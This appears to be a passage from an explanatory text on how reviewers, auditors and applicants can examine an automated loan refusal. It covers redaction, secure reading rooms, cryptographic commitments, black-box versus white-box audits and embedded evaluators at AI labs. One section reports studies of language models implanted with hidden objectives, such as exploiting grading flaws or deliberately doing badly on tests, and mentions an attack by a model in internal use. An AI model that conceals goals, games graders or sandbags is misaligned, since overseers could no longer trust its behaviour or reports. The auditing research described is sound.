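The lender would probably object most to showing the applicant how the officer reviewed her case, because the 40-second review and the unopened payslip are embarrassing and might help her in court. But these facts also help determine whether a person was meaningfully involved, and therefore which rights she has. If only the lender could see them, it could claim human involvement and nobody on her side could dispute it. She doesn't need the officer's name for this, and publishing it would expose an employee to blame for a screen somebody else designed.

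Whether she should see the threshold is less certain. The Court of Justice didn't require disclosure of the full algorithm, and she would learn little from 0.65 alone. But without the threshold she can't tell whether her application came close or was hopeless, and knowing it isn't enough to let her raise her score dishonestly. A lender with evidence of gaming could instead give her the income at which the result would have changed.

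The chain of thought contains statements about her, such as the claim that a smaller loan would still be hard to repay. She should be able to see and dispute them. The lender has to label them as "stated", or she may mistake them for the real reasons. Sending her the whole trace would be worse, because it would bury the income figure in pages of text. The Court had a similar concern about a description of every step.

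Operators need to find other misread payslips, but they can do this by comparing the extracted income with an image of the line it came from. They don't need to see anyone's address or union dues. If the line is ambiguous, they can pass the case to an investigator, who can see the whole document.

The auditor doesn't get a copy of the scoring model, because running tests on it answers most questions about a single refusal without exposing the weights. Secure rooms and cryptographic proofs are other ways to check a model without releasing it. The auditor should choose the tests the lender runs, because otherwise the auditor sees only what the lender chooses to show.

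Courts decide who may see the record in a lawsuit, but the lender can ask them to limit access. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each party and that party's lawyers. The lender could propose the same arrangement in a dispute over the loan. It would keep the scoring rules from competitors while still letting the applicant see the evidence she has to answer.

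### How access rules fail

Roles tend to accumulate permissions. One member of the risk team needs to see payslips for a project, so an administrator adds the permission to the "risk" role, which gives it to 80 people. Staff also keep old roles when they change jobs. The case-number condition limits the damage only if staff can't open cases for themselves. Every few months, the lender should compare the permissions people hold with those they have used, and withdraw any they haven't used. If roles are too narrow, colleagues start sharing passwords, and the access log then records the wrong reader.

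A worse failure is letting the organisation under review control the evidence. Dun & Bradstreet decided for itself what was secret, and OpenAI wanted to decide which conversations were relevant. This can go wrong even when the organisation is honest. If reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation hadn't noticed the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts, they would have worked with only a quarter of the material.

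The lender can give up some of this control in advance. Its contract with the auditor can state which fields the auditor will see and let the auditor draw the sample. A third party can hold the key to the encrypted records, so the lender can't block access alone. If the lender still refuses a request, it should record the reason and send the dispute to somebody independent, as the Court of Justice requires for secrets.

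Redaction can also remove the fact in dispute. Software that blacks out every amount on a payslip would protect the applicant's privacy but also hide the lender's mistake. Replacing each distinct value with a consistent label avoids this problem. An auditor who may not see anyone's income could still read that the payslip shows "amount A" and the scoring model received "amount B", and so find the error without learning either number. Equal values must get the same label however they are written, or "€4,200" and "4200.00" would also look like a discrepancy.

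Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The order in CK's favour became final in 2019, and the dispute about carrying it out was still before the courts in February 2025. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to answer a request for personal data, and up to two more if the request is complex. If the loan applicant asks on day 35 and the lender takes three months, she gets her answer around day 127. Under a 90-day retention rule, the lender would have deleted the deep record five weeks earlier without missing a deadline. Her request should therefore suspend deletion, as a complaint does, until she has had time to read the answer and object to it.

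## What reviewers miss when access is restricted, and how to make up for it

Under the lender's access rules, an outside auditor can have tests run on the scoring model but can't inspect it. Researchers have studied what reviewers miss by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its grading. Four teams with different access investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One failure among four teams is weak evidence about the effect of access, because teams also differ in skill and luck. *AuditBench* also cites a game in which black-box access (inputs and outputs only) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

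A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator that has no memory of earlier attempts. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model for a fixed time and names ten suspected behaviours. An attempt succeeds if any of the ten is right, and the investigator makes 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

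| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three other ways of prompting the model | About 35% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A white-box tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool, at 58.0%, gives the model plain text to continue instead of a question in a conversation. The continuation may contain information that the model withholds when it answers as an assistant. The investigator could also do this without help, but it didn't try in two-thirds of the attempts where it had the option. The tool helped because the second model did this work for the investigator.

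White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with only some models. On the easiest group to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models more resistant to confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 by pointing to features about AI regulation. In another, it identified features about programming competitions, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never worked out the behaviour.

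Reviewers therefore need tools they can use as well as access. An auditor who is allowed to read all 365,000 of the lender's traces from one year but has no way to search them gains little from that access. The results don't show that white-box access is worthless, because the investigator was a small model, the researchers had implanted every behaviour, and the main results come from versions of one open model.

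Both studies also tested models rather than records of single decisions. Their methods might help establish whether the lender's agent has learned to enter a plausible income when it can't read a payslip. But to find out which income the agent entered on 12 March, a reviewer should check the payslip and the extracted figure instead.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons why this was too little. An auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. No practical number of queries can prove that a fault is absent, though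 a few can be enough to prove that it exists.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with a model that might tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only try different users and compare the answers, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use the activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

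Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access and argue that every auditor should have at least that. Outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, whereas people can argue about what its code or training data imply. The same test also works on different systems and exposes no trade secrets. They accept that black-box access can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, so the disagreement is mainly about how often an auditor needs more access.

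Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. Suppose the lender claims that its agent misreads at most 1% of payslips. The auditor presumes the claim is true, gives the agent 500 payslips with known incomes, and counts 12 misreadings. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.5%, so the auditor can reject the claim without seeing any code or weights. But the auditor can't tell from this test whether the agent misread a particular applicant's payslip, or why the lender had stopped requiring a second reading.

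The AuditBench results weaken the 2024 case for white-box access, because the most successful tools in AuditBench needed only black-box access. The case for outside-the-box access has held up better. In the loan decision, the auditor would learn nothing about the misread income from the scoring model's weights, but could learn from the waiver of the second reading why nobody had to look for the error.

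### What an auditor may conclude from each level of access

An audit report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. "We found no errors" means little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tie an auditor's conclusions to how much access and time the auditor had. The levels are for companies that develop the most advanced models, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

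| Level | Typical access | Example of a justified conclusion | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access and some internal documents, for a few weeks | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
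| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, decision records and staff interviews, for months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything, for years | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
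| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, with unannounced inspections | The company kept to the agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but are less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 within months. They didn't consider the upper two levels feasible yet. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop holding, for example because the company has changed the model.

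A $300,000 review is too expensive for a €20,000 loan, but the lender's auditor can still copy the practice of stating which errors their own review could have missed.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes four categories of information from earlier work on compliance reviews and considers what an auditor loses without each. The middle column below applies them to the lender.

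| Information | At the lender | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: policies and responsibilities | Who may approve instructions and waivers | Who was accountable |
| Procedural: how staff and software should carry out the policies | The lending rules and the agent's instructions | Whether the checks were well designed |
| Operational: interviews, walkthroughs and incident records | How officers use the review screen | Whether the checks work in practice |
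| Technical: logs, test results and model weights | The payslip, the extracted income and the score | Whether the software worked correctly |

An auditor with only structural and procedural information would learn that the lender's rules required two readings of the income and that an authorised person had waived one of them. The paperwork would be in order, and the auditor could not find the mistake. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of daily operations revealed that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

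Partial access can still support a useful conclusion if the auditor words it narrowly. METR once reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether someone could retrain an open model to be dangerous. It worked only from documents, so it could recommend changes to the methods but not confirm how the model behaved. The lender's auditor might write: "In 50 records selected by the lender, each decision followed from the recorded income. We could not check the incomes." This is much more informative than "no errors found in 50 records", and a reader can see what to ask for next.

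If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw adverse inferences from the refusal, as financial auditing standards provide. The company would need a fair way to contest those inferences. In the loan case, the lender could reasonably refuse to share the scoring model's weights if it offered to run tests instead. It would struggle to justify withholding the payslip once the applicant had agreed to its release.

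### Reading rooms and cleared reviewers

There are several compromises between full access and refusal, and each requires the reviewer to trust somebody. In a reading room, the auditor works at the company's premises on a computer from which nothing can be copied. Gomez and colleagues would disable the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, cut off the outside network, and log everything the auditor does. The lender needs little more than a locked room and a laptop. The main drawbacks are travel and slower work.

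The auditor still has to trust that the computer contains the genuine records. Comparing their hashes with those an outside witness stored earlier would remove most of the need for that trust, provided the auditor brings the comparison software. A harder problem is that the log reveals what interested the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch, so that it can't prepare for the same tests next time. To be able to investigate leaks without watching the auditor, the lender could let an independent party keep the log and open it only if something leaks.

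If the lender alone decides which notes the auditor may take away, it can remove findings it dislikes. The contract should list what the auditor may not take, such as names and model weights, and require disputes to go to a third party.

Another option is to let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Companies planning a merger do this with "clean teams", whose members may read a competitor's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would cause a conflict of interest. An auditor could appoint two people to such a role and have them report their conclusions to the rest of the team. The company pays for background checks, and the two people may have to accept limits on their later work, which makes them harder to recruit.

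Everyone else must then rely on these two people's judgement without seeing the evidence. It helps if the company and the auditor each choose one of the two, and if the two write down their conclusions before discussing them. Fear of leaks is a weaker objection to giving auditors access than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a rival.

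### Questions that the company runs for the reviewer

An auditor can also test a system without direct access to it. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops a test on them, and submits the test for the company to run on the real model and data. The auditor learns the result, and the model never leaves the company's servers.

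This would work well for the lender. By early May, its agent has processed about 60,000 applications under the same instructions as LN-04417. The auditor could practise on invented payslips, then write a program for the lender to run on the real ones. The program would have a different model read the income from each payslip and compare it with the income used for scoring. The lender would then return the identifiers of the decisions where the two figures differ. These would probably include LN-04417, and the auditor wouldn't have seen anyone's income.

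The lender could remove awkward cases from the list before handing it over. To check for this, the auditor can draw a random sample of the supposedly matching applications, after the lender has fixed its answer, and inspect those payslips in the reading room. If 10% of them were really mismatches, a sample of 50 would include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If only 1% were, that chance would fall to 39%, and the auditor would need a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95%, which would still avoid most of the reading.

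Combined answers can also reveal more than intended. If the auditor asks how many applicants earn less than €2,500, then asks again with one applicant excluded, the difference reveals whether that applicant does. The lender can refuse questions about very small groups, but it also has to check the whole series of questions, since each may be harmless alone. Similarly, Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations might let an outsider reconstruct a model's weights, and suggest that an independent process should settle disputes over requests for such combinations.

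When material is too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditor. This takes little effort, but the auditor has to trust the model's output as well as the company's choice of material and instructions. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation overlooked a large amount of data even though they worked for the investigators. A summary of LN-04417 might accurately state that the applicant's recorded income was too low but omit the payslip. The auditor should choose the model, write its instructions and check its work against some of the originals. If the company won't allow this, the audit report should describe the summary as the company's statement.

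Secure hardware reduces the need to trust whoever runs the test. Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, whose contents are hidden even from the owner of the computer. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there. The lender could load its scoring model and the auditor could load the test cases, and neither would see what the other supplied. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft. As of January 2026, they had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

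Setting this up takes specialist work, and both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement also can't show that the data were genuine.

### Revealing one line, or no figures at all

The separately salted hashes that let the lender redact a record also act as commitments, because a field changed later would no longer match its hash. The same method works on images. When the applicant uploads her payslip, the lender's software could cut the image into 40 strips, one for each line, and hash each strip with its own secret salt.

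An auditor who later asks about LN-04417 would need to see only the strip with the monthly income and the field that the scoring model received. The strip shows €4,200 and the field contains €2,400. Both match commitments that the lender made on the day of the refusal, and the auditor never sees the applicant's address or union dues. The hashing takes a fraction of a second, but the lender has to do it at the time of the refusal, because a commitment made after the complaint would prove much less.

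The auditor still has to trust that the software hashed the real upload. The auditor also can't ask to see a field, such as a waiver, without knowing that the record contains it. The lender should therefore also commit to a list of all the field names and give every reviewer that list.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed combining such proofs with commitments made in advance. An agency could then prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule or anyone's data.

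Proving that two hidden incomes are equal is one of the simpler cases. It uses a commitment with more structure than an ordinary hash:

C = gˣ · hʳ

Here *x* is the income and *r* is a secret random number that hides it. The numbers *g* and *h* are public, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Nobody may know how to write *h* as a power of *g*. Suppose C₁ is the commitment to the income on the payslip and C₂ the commitment to the income used for scoring. Dividing one by the other gives

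C₁ / C₂ = g^(x₁ − x₂) · h^(r₁ − r₂)

If the incomes are equal, the part with *g* disappears. The lender then reveals only the difference r₁ − r₂, and the auditor checks that *h* raised to this power equals what is left. For LN-04417, the factor g¹⁸⁰⁰ would remain, and with large enough numbers the lender would have no known way to find a false difference that passes the check. The auditor would learn that the incomes differ without learning either of them.

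The proof is useful only if C₁ contains the true income. If the lender's agent misreads the income on the payslip as €2,400 and the software commits to that figure twice, the proof succeeds and the mistake stays hidden. An employer could prevent this by issuing an electronic payslip that includes a signed commitment to the salary. Until employers do so, the strip of the image is better evidence because a person can read it.

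The computing time depends on what the lender wants to prove. A computer can check the equality above in a fraction of a second. Proving that a small scoring model returned 0.61 takes longer, and proving what a language model did takes much longer. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports a proving time of just under 15 minutes for one inference by a model with 13 billion weights. Later systems may be faster, but the lender has little reason to wait for them, because even a perfect proof that 0.61 followed from an income of €2,400 would only make the wrongful refusal look more justified.

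### What became of the pledges on embedded evaluators

All these methods let a company keep outsiders at a distance, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the case for this. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but some serious risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model in internal use. Risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testing a finished model can't reveal.

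In late September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" as one of several voluntary steps. The article reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and less power than the companies they assess.

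Negotiations soon turned to who would control the reports. Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

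Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raised a separate concern about financial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A financial tie gives outsiders a good reason to doubt a favourable review, even though it doesn't prove that the review is biased.

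By mid-October, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

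Even when reviewers have seen a great deal, their readers may not see much of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with its researchers, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have disagreed with METR's reading if they had seen it.

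Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would have helped others speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This reason is serious but also convenient for a company with commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

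METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on what was missing. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lender's auditor should ask for the same right. The auditor could then report that the lender withheld the reasons for waiving the second reading, and that the auditor therefore couldn't judge whether the waiver was reasonable. The applicant's lawyer would then know which document to request.

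### Audits that the law requires

A voluntary pledge leaves the company free to choose its evaluator and to end the arrangement. Some laws limit that freedom. Cen and Alur list New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit before first use and every year afterwards, and to publish a summary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, limits how many years in a row the same auditor may do them, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act relies more on providers' own assessments but involves outside bodies in some cases.

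A legal duty to commission an audit does not determine what the auditor gets to see. New York's bias audits compare outcomes between groups, and totals may be enough for that. If a similar law applied to credit, the lender could pass its audit every year while its agent misread payslips equally often in every group, because nobody would have compared the payslips with the incomes used for scoring.
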